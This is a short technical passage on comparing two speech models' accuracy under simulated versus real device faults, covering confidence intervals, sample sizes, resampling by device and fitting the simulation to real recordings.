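The simulation understates the loss for model X by nine points and for model Y by two. It also puts X ahead, while Y is ahead on the real fault. If two sets of answers differ in correctness on a fifth of the clips, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about

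$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{300}} \approx \pm 5 \text{ points}$$

The simulation's nine-point error is therefore clear, but Y's four-point lead is uncertain. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points would take about 1,230 clips. These calculations assume the clips are independent, so the developer should also compute the interval by resampling whole devices, which usually makes it wider.

If the simulation is far off, the developer can fit it to the recordings from eight of the devices, as Patel and colleagues fitted noise to real places, and check it on the other seven. The developer could also train on the real recordings. In *On monoaural speech enhancement for automatic recognition of real noisy speech* (2022), about three hours of real recordings cut the word error rate from 21.2% to 17.2%. The check must then exclude any device used for training or fitting.
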